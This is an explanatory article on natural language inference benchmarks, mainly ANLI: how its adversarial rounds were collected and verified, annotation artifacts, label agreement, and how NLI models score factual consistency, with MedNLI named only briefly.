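# ANLI and MedNLI: natural language inference benchmarks and their use in judging factual consistency

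## Natural language inference and factual consistency

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or program assumes that one text, the premise, is true and judges whether a second text, the hypothesis, follows from it. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. Older work calls the task recognizing textual entailment (RTE). Researchers first used it to measure how well programs understand language, and now also use it to check whether a language model's output is supported by its source documents.

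ANLI and MedNLI make natural language inference (NLI) harder in different ways. For ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to write hypotheses that fooled the best models they could train. For MedNLI, Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, had clinicians write statements about sentences from patient records. A high score on either dataset suggests that a model could check generated text, but how strongly it suggests this depends on what the labels mean and what the checker has to decide.

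### The three labels

Take as premise the sentence "The noon ferry left Bergen on Tuesday with forty passengers aboard." One hypothesis for each label might be:

- Entailment: "A boat carried people out of Bergen on Tuesday."
- Contradiction: "Tuesday's noon ferry sailed empty."
- Neutral: "Most of the passengers were tourists."

The neutral hypothesis may well be true. Its label records only that the premise does not settle the matter.

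The labels reflect what a careful reader would conclude, which is a looser standard than logical proof. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for one of a series of public RTE competitions, repeats the usual definition that a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) sets out more specific rules that annotators followed in an earlier round. A very probable inference counted as entailment even if it was not certain. Annotators could assume common knowledge, for instance that a country's capital lies inside that country. But the text had to entail the whole hypothesis, so they answered "no" if even one detail went beyond the text.

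*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) tests several logical definitions of entailment and finds counterexamples to each. Under one of them, a text entails a hypothesis if it is impossible for the text to be true and the hypothesis false. This is too loose, because a self-contradictory text can never be true and would therefore entail every statement, even on unrelated subjects. It is also too strict, because it excludes inferences that ordinary readers make. Readers infer "There are Algerians in France" from "There are Algerians in Paris", although Paris could one day belong to another country. They also infer "Some of the passengers died" from "Most of the passengers survived", although most would still have survived if everyone had. The paper's final definition is close to the usual one, but it is based on what a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring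 rather than what the reader would in fact infer.

Most inferences in NLI data depend on the meanings of words. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the example of "Tom is thin", which entails "Tom is not overweight" because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. This inference is not valid in formal logic, where it would have to hold whatever those words meant. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from wording and grammar, from implied ones, which take a further step such as applying world knowledge or interpreting a figure of speech. In most existing benchmarks, the entailments are mainly explicit.

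### SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER

The early competitions supplied too few examples to train a neural network; the 2007 round had 1,600 pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 pairs for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 crowd workers saw photo captions without the photos. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

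Both captions in an SNLI pair describe one photo, so annotators could assume a single scene. This assumption matters when, in an example from Bowman and colleagues, one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The two sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral otherwise. Annotators still disagreed fairly often. Four more people labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and while at least three of the five labels matched in 98% of cases, all five matched in only 58%. Agreement was lowest on neutral. *Distributed NLI* (2021) treats such disagreement as a consequence of a deliberate choice, which it traces to the linguist Christopher Manning, to let untrained people make the inferences that come naturally to them without imposing a strict logical rule.

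Photo captions are a narrow kind of English. They describe visible scenes, so words like "yesterday", "know" and "should" rarely affect the answer. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs gathered by repeating the SNLI procedure on ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The "matched" half of the test set comes from those five, and the "mismatched" half comes from the other five to test how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text. A neural model that was close to the best of its day scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on MultiNLI.

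FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a fact-checking dataset. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims by restating facts from Wikipedia and then altering many of them, for example by negating a claim or swapping one person for another. In a second stage, annotators labeled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo and, for the first two labels, selected the sentences that served as evidence. These labels correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral, but a FEVER system has to find its own premise in Wikipedia. The best baseline labeled 50.9% of claims correctly, but only 31.9% when it also had to return the correct evidence. Nie and colleagues later trained some of their models on a version that removes the search by pairing each claim with evidence already retrieved by another system.

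FEVER is also stricter than SNLI about outside knowledge. SNLI's instructions told workers to use the caption and what they knew about the world, while FEVER's annotators had to leave their world knowledge out. For example, given only a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, they were supposed to label "Shakira is Canadian" as NotEnoughInfo, because a person can hold two citizenships. A model trained on both datasets therefore learns two somewhat different standards for what a text supports.

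### Annotation artifacts

Crowd workers who must write thousands of hypotheses fall into habits. They often contradict a caption by adding "not" or by saying that the people in it are asleep. To write something that might be true, they may invent a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and for an entailment they can simply replace "dog" with "animal". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called such patterns annotation artifacts, meaning regularities in the writing that reveal the label without any inference. They suspected that SNLI's instructions had encouraged some of these patterns, since the sample answers about the two dogs contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

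To measure the effect, they trained a hypothesis-only model, a classifier that is given the hypothesis but not the premise. It should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right for 34.3% of the SNLI test set and about 35% of MultiNLI's. Their simple classifier used single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two halves of MultiNLI.

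To test whether full NLI models also rely on clues in the hypothesis alone, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only model got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They then ran three established NLI models on both parts. The best of them scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The hard score is far above chance, so the model had learned something about how premise and hypothesis relate, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability at inference.

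Artifacts are hard to remove from a finished dataset. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a clue to those labels instead. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on pairs written by large language models, and that a classifier trained on one model's pairs transfers better to other models' pairs than to SNLI. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model was still most confident about contradictions, with "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest clues. A factual consistency checker with this bias would tend to reject negative statements regardless of what the source contained.

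### Factual consistency

A generated text is factually consistent with its source if the source supports everything the text states, regardless of whether those statements are true in the world. Honovich and colleagues (2022) adopted this strict definition in *TRUE*, which compares methods for checking consistency across summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking claims. They excluded opinions and small talk, which make no factual claims.

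A summary can be true and still be inconsistent with its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never mentions the year of the election, but the journalist's own one-sentence summary and one model's summary both put it in 2016. The year is correct, but it can't be inferred from the article, so both summaries fail the strict definition of consistency.

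Maynez and colleagues did not consider such additions always a fault, since a good summary may draw on background knowledge. Honovich and colleagues preferred the strict rule because people's judgments about what is true in the world vary with their knowledge and beliefs, while anyone can compare a text with its source. The strict rule does more harm when unsupported additions are often true. When Maynez and colleagues had people examine summaries of 500 BBC articles, over 90% of the added information was wrong, so the rule rejected little that was true. It can reject more true information in question answering, where a correct answer often includes correct extra detail. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human judgments on 900 answers and found that labelling methods close to the strict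 rule erred mostly by rejecting answers that people accepted as factually correct.

Valjakka and colleagues use symbols to distinguish unsupported claims from contradicted ones. Let R be the source (in their study, a short reference answer) and c a claim. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts it. A claim is unsupported when R ⊨ c does not hold, which is a weaker condition than R ⊨ ¬c. For example, the BBC article neither supports nor contradicts the year 2016. A text is inconsistent with its source if it contains even one unsupported claim.

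This is close to what an NLI model already does. The source is the premise and the generated statement is the hypothesis. Entailment means "supported", while contradiction and neutral both mean "not supported", so a consistency checker should reject either. In one example from *TRUE*, a news item reports that the activist Phyllis Schlafly died aged 92 and the summary gives her age as 87, which is a contradiction. The year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary would be neutral. Honovich and colleagues converted FEVER in the same way, counting supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent.

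A checker usually uses the probability that the NLI model assigns to entailment, called the entailment score. Systems differ in how they compute and combine these scores. Maynez and colleagues provided early evidence that the approach works when they found that measures of entailment tracked human judgments of faithfulness better than ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Valjakka and colleagues point out that the entailment score cannot distinguish an unsupported statement that happens to be true from one that is false.

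### Accuracy and ROC AUC

Researchers normally report results on NLI datasets as accuracy, the percentage of examples a model labels correctly. ANLI's test sets contain the three labels in equal numbers, so guessing at random or always giving the same label scores about 33%.

Accuracy becomes harder to interpret once contradiction and neutral merge into "not supported". On SNLI, as Bowman and colleagues noted, a program that always answers "not entailed" then scores 66%. Consistency datasets can be far more imbalanced. Of the summaries in *TRUE* that come from Maynez and colleagues, only 10.2% are consistent, so a checker that rejects everything would be 89.8% accurate. On another summarization dataset in the same collection, where 81.6% are consistent, the same checker would score 18.4%.

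Honovich and colleagues therefore report ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how many inconsistent texts a checker catches, and how many consistent ones it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off score. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists that the area is the probability of correctly ranking a randomly chosen pair of patients, one diseased and one healthy. For a consistency checker, it is the probability that a random consistent text scores above a random inconsistent one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

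ROC AUC is the share of pairs, each with one consistent and one inconsistent summary, in which the checker scores the consistent summary higher. A tie counts as half a pair. Suppose a checker gives three consistent summaries the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two inconsistent ones 0.6 and 0.2. The consistent summary scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. If the 0.4 rose to 0.6, that pair would be tied and the ROC AUC would be 5.5/6, or about 92%.

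The share of consistent texts in a dataset does not by itself raise or lower ROC AUC, and the result is the same whether the checker is treated as detecting consistent texts or inconsistent ones. But ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show which cut-off to use, and anyone using the checker still has to choose one. With the original five scores, accepting every summary above 0.5 gets three out of five right, and accepting every summary above 0.65 gets four right, but the ROC AUC is 83 in both cases.

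## How the three rounds of ANLI were collected

By the late 2010s, language benchmarks were becoming too easy soon after their release. Nie and colleagues estimate that programs took about 15 years to approach human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven years to surpass it on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks released in 2018, models reached human level in less than a year, according to Meta AI (2020), and they soon did the same on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Annotation artifacts also made these scores hard to trust. Nie and colleagues therefore wanted a data collection method they could repeat whenever models caught up with the existing test.

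Nie and colleagues called their procedure HAMLET (Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Enabled Training). In each round, people write examples that the target model misclassifies. The target is the best model the researchers have been able to train. The researchers then train a stronger model on the new examples and use it as the target in the next round. They ran three rounds, which produced the datasets A1, A2 and A3.

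### Writing a hypothesis

The writers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each writer received a premise, which was a passage of several sentences, and a target label. They had to write a hypothesis that deserved the target label but that the model would label differently. The instructions avoided technical terms and described the labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and "neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect" given the passage.

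After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the target model gave each of the three labels. If the model chose the wrong label, the writer explained why it might have failed, and the job was over. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried again with the same passage and label. The limit was five tries in A1 and ten in A2 and A3. The changes in probability showed writers which kinds of wording brought the model closer to a mistake.

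One passage in A1 describes Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, and mentions his assassination. The target label was entailment, and the writer submitted "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The model predicted neutral. The writer explained that an assassination requires another person, and that the system had probably failed to recognise the phrase "laid waste".

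The inference is easy for a person, but the wording is odd, since English speakers usually use "lay waste to" for cities or crops. Writers who earn more for fooling a model have a reason to choose unusual phrases. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), several of whom also wrote the ANLI paper, acknowledge in *Dynabench* that collecting only adversarial examples raises the risk of unnatural data.

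### Checking the label

Writers could easily make the model disagree with a target label by writing a hypothesis that didn't fit the label. For example, a writer asked for a contradiction could submit a neutral statement, and a model that correctly answered "neutral" would appear to be wrong. Nie and colleagues therefore had other people check every example that the model appeared to get wrong, and paid writers a bonus only if the hypothesis fooled the model and passed this check.

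Two verifiers labelled each of these examples, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. Both verifiers chose entailment for the García example, so it passed. An A2 example needed the third verifier. Its passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer's target was contradiction, and they wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment. One verifier chose contradiction and another chose neutral, and the third chose contradiction.

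What happened to an example depended on the model's answer and the verifiers' votes:

- If the model chose the target label, the example went into the training set without any check.
- If the model was wrong and two verifiers agreed with the writer, the example could go into the training, development or test set. These are the verified examples.
- If two verifiers agreed on a different label from the writer's, they overruled the writer, and the example went into the training set only.
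- If three verifiers chose three different labels, Nie and colleagues discarded the example.

The development and test sets therefore contain only verified examples. In A1, writers wrote examples against a single model, which by construction gets every A1 test example wrong.

No second person checked the labels of most training examples. Across all three rounds, the target models gave the intended label to about 81% of the hypotheses. None of these could enter the development or test sets, so they make up more than four-fifths of the training data. Their labels are the ones the writers were asked to aim for, and the model's agreement is some evidence that a label is right. Nie and colleagues compared models trained on either verified or unverified examples, in equal amounts. Those trained on verified examples did far better, and in the later rounds those trained only on unverified examples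 did no better than chance.

A label that passes verification can still become wrong over time. An A2 passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the writer and both verifiers labelled it entailment. The writer's explanation depends on the year being 2019. A model that uses today's date would be right to reject the hypothesis, but the benchmark would count its answer as an error. An expert who reviewed 500 development examples from each round flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

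### Balanced labels and separate writers

The training data is 42% neutral, 32% entailment and 26% contradiction, whereas the test sets are balanced. A model that learned to favour neutral from the training data would gain no advantage on the test sets.

The test sets also include examples by writers whose work never appears in the training data. Earlier research had found that a model can learn individual writers' habits and recognise them in the test set, which raises its score without improving its inference. Excluding some writers from the training data makes it possible to measure this effect. Models trained on all of ANLI scored three to five points lower on these writers' examples than on the full test sets, a difference that Nie and colleagues consider negligible.

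### The three rounds

The target model in A1 was BERT-Large, a 2018 language model that Nie and colleagues had trained further on SNLI and MultiNLI. For A2 they switched to RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer and on more text. They trained it further on SNLI, MultiNLI, the version of FEVER with evidence already attached, and A1. For A3, they added A2 to this training data.

In A2 and A3, the target was a group of RoBERTa models that differed only in the random seed used in training. The system picked one at random for each attempt. Writers could not rely on the quirks of one model, so successful hypotheses were more likely to exploit weaknesses that the models shared.

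The passages for A1 and A2 came from Wikipedia through HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and no passage appears in both rounds. The A1 passages were 250 to 600 characters long. A3 added news articles, short stories and children's books, transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates, how-to instructions from the website WikiHow, and longer passages from one of the RTE competitions. The A3 test set is balanced across these sources, with 200 of its 1,200 examples from Wikipedia.

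| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-Large | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| NLI data used to train the target | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1 | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1, A2 |
| Passage sources | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, WikiHow, RTE |
| Passages | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
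| Development / test examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Model error rate before verification | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Model error rate after verification | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |
| Seconds per verified example, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) |
| Fleiss' kappa, development and test sets | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

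ANLI has 162,865 training examples and 3,200 each for development and testing, which is small compared with SNLI and MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of writing and checking an ANLI example at about $1.00, compared with roughly $0.50 for a validated SNLI example and $0.64 for a MultiNLI example. They expected the cost to rise in later rounds because writers need more attempts to fool a better model.

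### Error rates

The error rate before verification is the share of hypotheses for which the model's answer differed from the target label. The rate after verification counts only the errors that other people confirmed. Verifiers confirmed about 62% of the apparent errors in A1, but only about half in A2 and A3. In the remaining cases, the verifiers overruled the writer or could not agree, and the model's answer may sometimes have been better. Without verification, the reported error rates for A2 and A3 would have been about twice as high.

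The verified rate fell from 18.33% in A1 to 8.07% in A2, but adversarial training can't explain the whole drop. Nie and colleagues also replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa and added FEVER to the training data. They doubled the number of tries writers were allowed, which may have lowered the rate by itself because writers could make more failed attempts on the passages where the model was hardest to fool.

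Comparing A2 with the Wikipedia part of A3 is fairer, because both allowed ten tries and targeted RoBERTa models. The main change was the addition of the A2 training data. The verified error rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%, while the mean number of tries rose from 6.4 to 7.4. This suggests that training on a round of adversarial examples makes a model harder to fool on similar text, though one round made only a modest difference. Across all of A3's sources, the error rate was 8.60%, slightly higher than in A2, so the improvement didn't fully carry over to unfamiliar kinds of writing.

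Even at the lowest of these rates, untrained people could fool the model without much trouble. In A2, the slowest round, half of the verified examples took about three minutes or less.

### Agreement between verifiers

Fleiss' kappa measures how much several people's labels agree beyond chance, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Nie and colleagues calculated it from the labels of the writer and the first two verifiers, and got 0.72 for A1, 0.69 for A2 and 0.68 for A3. For comparison, they give 0.70 for SNLI and 0.68 for FEVER.

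The comparison is biased in ANLI's favor because its kappa covers only the development and test sets, from which Nie and colleagues had already removed every example that failed verification. For each remaining example, either both of the first two verifiers agreed with the writer, or one of them and a third verifier did.

This makes it possible to work out how often the third verifier was needed. Let *s* be the share of examples on which the first two verifiers split. Three people form three pairs. When all three agree, all three pairs match, and when one verifier dissents, only one pair does. The average agreement is therefore (1 − *s*) + *s*/3, or 1 − 2*s*/3. With three balanced labels, chance agreement is about 1/3. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that is possible:

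κ = (1 − 2*s*/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1 − *s*

A kappa of 0.72 thus means that the first two verifiers disagreed on about 28% of the A1 examples. For A3, the figure is about 32%. So for roughly three in ten of ANLI's test labels, the writer and two verifiers agreed on the label and one verifier disagreed. Some of the verifiers who disagreed were no doubt careless, but others may have had a different, reasonable reading. In the melee weapons example, a passage that calls a weapon suitable for close combat arguably leaves open whether someone could throw it.

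### Plans for further rounds

Meta AI, then called Facebook AI, wrote when it announced ANLI that the approach made the task "impossible to saturate". If a model learned a bias, researchers could add a round of examples to expose it. This argument applies to the procedure, but the A1, A2 and A3 test sets are fixed, and models can saturate them like any others. Keeping the benchmark unsaturated would require someone to pay for a new round.

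The same company soon built a platform for that purpose. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) presented a website where people could try to fool current models on four language tasks, including NLI. Once new models could handle most of the examples that had fooled earlier ones, researchers would start another round with the new models as targets.

ANLI's three rounds became the first three rounds of the NLI task on Dynabench, and Kiela and colleagues reported in 2021 that a fourth had begun. The fourth round drew its passages from a more varied set of Wikipedia's featured articles. Writers tried to fool two models with different architectures, partly to avoid tailoring the dataset to the weaknesses of one kind of model. For each example, they also explained why the label was right and why the model might be wrong.

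The fourth round seems to have been small at that point. Kiela and colleagues list 170,294 NLI examples over four rounds, only 1,029 more than the three rounds of ANLI contain. They also give a verified error rate of 33.24% for the task. This probably describes the fourth round alone, since the first three rounds had a rate of 9.52% and supplied nearly all the examples, so an average over all four rounds would be much lower.

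No fourth round seems to have been added to the public benchmark. *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes how Dynabench scores models, lists only ANLI's first three rounds among the datasets used to rank NLI models. Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues still called ANLI an ongoing project in *Dynatask* (2022), but Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "anli"*, which accompanies the widely used public copy, describes three rounds. Published ANLI scores therefore normally refer to test sets that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa.

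Kiela and colleagues say that scores from different rounds of a continually renewed benchmark would not be comparable, although they note that machine translation researchers already accept this in their yearly competitions. They add that writers might focus so much on the latest model's weaknesses that later models lose the ability to handle older examples. They recommend continuing to test on every round, along with any good fixed test sets.

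### An experiment with twenty rounds

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested on a small scale what happens when adversarial collection continues for many more rounds. They collected 20 rounds of hypotheses about ten passages, with 550 hypotheses per round, and merged neutral and contradiction into a single "not entailed" label. One group of writers worked against a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Another group worked against the original model throughout, and a third wrote without any model.

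Wallace and colleagues trained a model on each group's data and tested it on about 980 examples that NLI researchers had written without trying to fool a particular model. For the first four rounds, the data from the group without a model gave the highest accuracy. By the twentieth round the order had reversed, and the model trained on examples written against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on examples written without a model. Writers also found the updated model harder to fool as the rounds went on, while their success against the unchanged model stayed roughly constant.

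The experiment supports the idea behind HAMLET, but its conditions were very different from ANLI's. The test questions concerned the same ten passages as the training data, and each passage had about 55 hypotheses by the end of the first round. ANLI has nearly 11,000 passages, with an average of between 9 and 18 hypotheses each, and models are tested on passages that were not in their training data. Wallace and colleagues argue that adversarial collection would bring similar gains on a larger scale, but that would take many more rounds than ANLI's three.

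## What ANLI tests and what its scores mean

ANLI's writers could use any kind of inference that fooled the target model, so nobody decided in advance which skills the benchmark would test. To find out which kinds the writers had used, Nie and colleagues had an expert linguist read 500 development examples from each round and mark every kind of inference that each one required.

### Kinds of inference

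| Type | What it covers | A1 | A2 | A3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical and quantitative | Dates, ages, counts, amounts | 38% | 32% | 10% | 27% |
| Reference and names | Pronouns, different names for one person or thing | 13% | 20% | 18% | 17% |
| Standard | Negation, "and" and "or", comparison, cause and effect | 18% | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Lexical | Synonyms, antonyms and other word meanings | 13% | 21% | 27% | 22% |
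| Tricky | Wordplay, rearranged sentences, unstated implications | 22% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Reasoning and facts | Knowledge or assumptions from outside the passage | 53% | 59% | 63% | 58% |

In one A3 example, a news story describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. A reader has to connect "its" with the goose and assume that people who chant a name think it is the right one. The target model predicted neutral, but the label is entailment.

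Nie and colleagues give the share of numerical inference in A3 as 10% in their table and 17% in their text. For a later study, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2022), an expert spent several hundred hours labelling all 3,200 development examples, marking a type of inference only if a person would need it to reach the right answer. The expert found numerical inference in 20.3% of A3 examples, which is much closer to 17%. If the true share were 20%, a random 500 of A3's 1,200 examples would almost never show 10%. The later study may have used slightly broader criteria, though, since its figures for A1 and A2 (40.8% and 38.5%) are also higher than the earlier ones.

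By either count, numerical inference is less common in A3. Williams and colleagues' figures point to the new sources as the cause of this large drop, because they gave writers fewer numbers to work with. Only 3.5% of the fiction examples were numerical, and 10.5% of those based on how-to instructions. On Wikipedia text, the share hardly changed over the three rounds. Numerical inference appears in 39.7% of the 2,200 development examples based on Wikipedia. A1 and A2 supply 2,000 of these, and subtracting them leaves about 80 numerical examples among the 200 in A3, or 40%. For the small drop between A1 and A2, Williams and colleagues suggest that models had learned to handle numbers from the earlier round, so writers tried something else.

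### Outside facts

The largest category, reasoning and facts, includes facts about the world, relations such as Germany being in Europe, and judgments about how plausible a statement is. It covers 58% to 64% of each round in the full annotation, but examples that need a particular fact make up only about 19% of A1 and 25% of A2 and A3.

In one A3 example, a news report describes a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost. The hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary", and the label is entailment because lampposts don't normally move. The report never mentions that the lamppost was stationary, which would matter if every statement had to come from the source.

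Neutral examples make up much of the category. Based on the shares that Williams and colleagues report for each label, about 91% of neutral examples involve this kind of reasoning, compared with about half of entailments and 43% of contradictions. A typical neutral hypothesis is likely to be true but goes beyond the passage. For example, one passage names the parents of Sir Hugh Montgomery, and the hypothesis is that he had at least one sibling.

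These percentages are rough because the experts disagreed about what counts as reasoning. A second expert relabelled 300 of the examples and marked reasoning on 226 of them, while the first had marked it on 176. They agreed on 59%, but would have agreed on about 54% by chance if each had applied the label at random that often. For numerical inference, they agreed on 89%, against about 55% expected by chance. ANLI certainly contains many examples that depend on outside knowledge, but the 58% average is much less reliable than the figures for numerical inference.

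### The hardest types

Williams and colleagues also compared eight models: the targets from the three rounds and five others trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all of ANLI. For each type of inference, they averaged the probability that each model assigned to the correct label. Tricky inferences were the hardest overall, followed by reasoning and reference. Among the more common subtypes, models did worst on outside facts, coreference (recognising that two expressions refer to the same thing), negation and changes in sentence structure. They also did badly on some rarer subtypes, such as idioms and counting items mentioned in a passage.

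Difficulty varies fairly little between types and depends more on the round an example came from. ALBERT-XXLarge, the best of the eight models, gave the correct label an average probability of 0.64 on numerical examples, 0.61 on reasoning and reference, and 0.56 on tricky examples. Some of this gap comes from the mix of rounds, since A1 is the easiest round and has the most numerical examples. Within A1, the same model did slightly better on reasoning (0.77) than on numerical examples (0.74). In A3, two other models, RoBERTa and BART, did better on tricky examples than on any other type.

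### Label errors

The main annotator disagreed with the official label on 3.3% of A1, 2.5% of A2 and 2.2% of A3. The true rate of wrong labels may be higher, because among the 300 examples that both experts read, the first found 8 wrong labels and the second found 17.

In one A2 example, the passage gives the date of Albert Levitt's death as June 18, 1968, and the hypothesis puts it in the summer of 1978. The target model correctly predicted contradiction, but the official label is neutral. The example therefore entered the development set as one of the model's mistakes, and any later model that predicts contradiction is marked wrong.

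Other labels depend on how strictly one reads the hypothesis. In an A3 story, Greg answers a survey and gives "all the information he felt comfortable sharing". The hypothesis is that he gave *some* of this information. The writer and both verifiers chose contradiction, because people usually say "some" when they mean "not all". But in logic "all" implies "some", so entailment would also be a defensible answer.

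ANLI has few duplicates or conflicting labels. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, cleaned the dataset to reuse its contradictions in a test of AI search agents. They removed 166 duplicates and four pairs with inconsistent labels from 169,265 pairs, or about one in a thousand. This kind of check only finds faults in pairs that appear more than once, so it would miss the error about Levitt.

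### The 2019 scores

The table gives accuracy on the ANLI and SNLI test sets and on the matched half of MultiNLI's development set. "All" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and the three rounds of ANLI. XLNet is a 2019 language model whose design differs from that of BERT and RoBERTa. Later models have scored higher.

| Model | Training data | A1 | A2 | A3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
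| BERT (A1 target) | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI, A1, A2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| BERT | All | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | All | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa (A2 target) | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa (A3 target) | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1, A2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
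| RoBERTa | All | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | All | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |

BERT scores zero on A1 because the test set includes only hypotheses that BERT misclassified. The score therefore doesn't measure how often BERT fails. Its verified error rate in the A1 collection round was about 18%.

The targets in A2 and A3 could score above zero because an example that fooled one of the RoBERTa models in the group might not fool the others. Such examples usually fooled the others too, and the targets scored 19.3% on A2 and 20.4% on A3, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues concluded that writers had found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models. A RoBERTa model that was never a target and was trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI also scored below chance on both rounds.

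BERT is weaker than RoBERTa on SNLI, MultiNLI and A1, but it scored higher on some of the sets written to fool RoBERTa. BERT scored 33.4% on A3 after training on SNLI, MultiNLI, A1 and A2, while the RoBERTa target, trained on the same data plus FEVER, scored 20.4%. When both models trained on all the data, RoBERTa led BERT by 16 points on A1 but by less than one point on A2 and A3, where XLNet beat them both.

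Nie and colleagues explain that the three models have different weaknesses, perhaps because they learned from different text. This difference favors BERT and XLNet because of how the test examples were chosen. If two models each misjudge 100 out of 1,000 hypotheses and share 50 of those errors, they are equally accurate, but on a test set made up of the first model's errors, the first scores 0% and the second scores 50%. A third model that misjudges 200 of the hypotheses but shares only 40 errors with the first would score 60%, the highest of the three, despite making twice as many mistakes overall.

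### Hypothesis-only scores

RoBERTa scored 24 points higher on A1 when given the premise, but only 2.6 points higher on A2 and 1.6 on A3. With 1,000 to 1,200 test examples per round, sampling error can move a score by about three points in either direction, so the gains on A2 and A3 may be due to chance.

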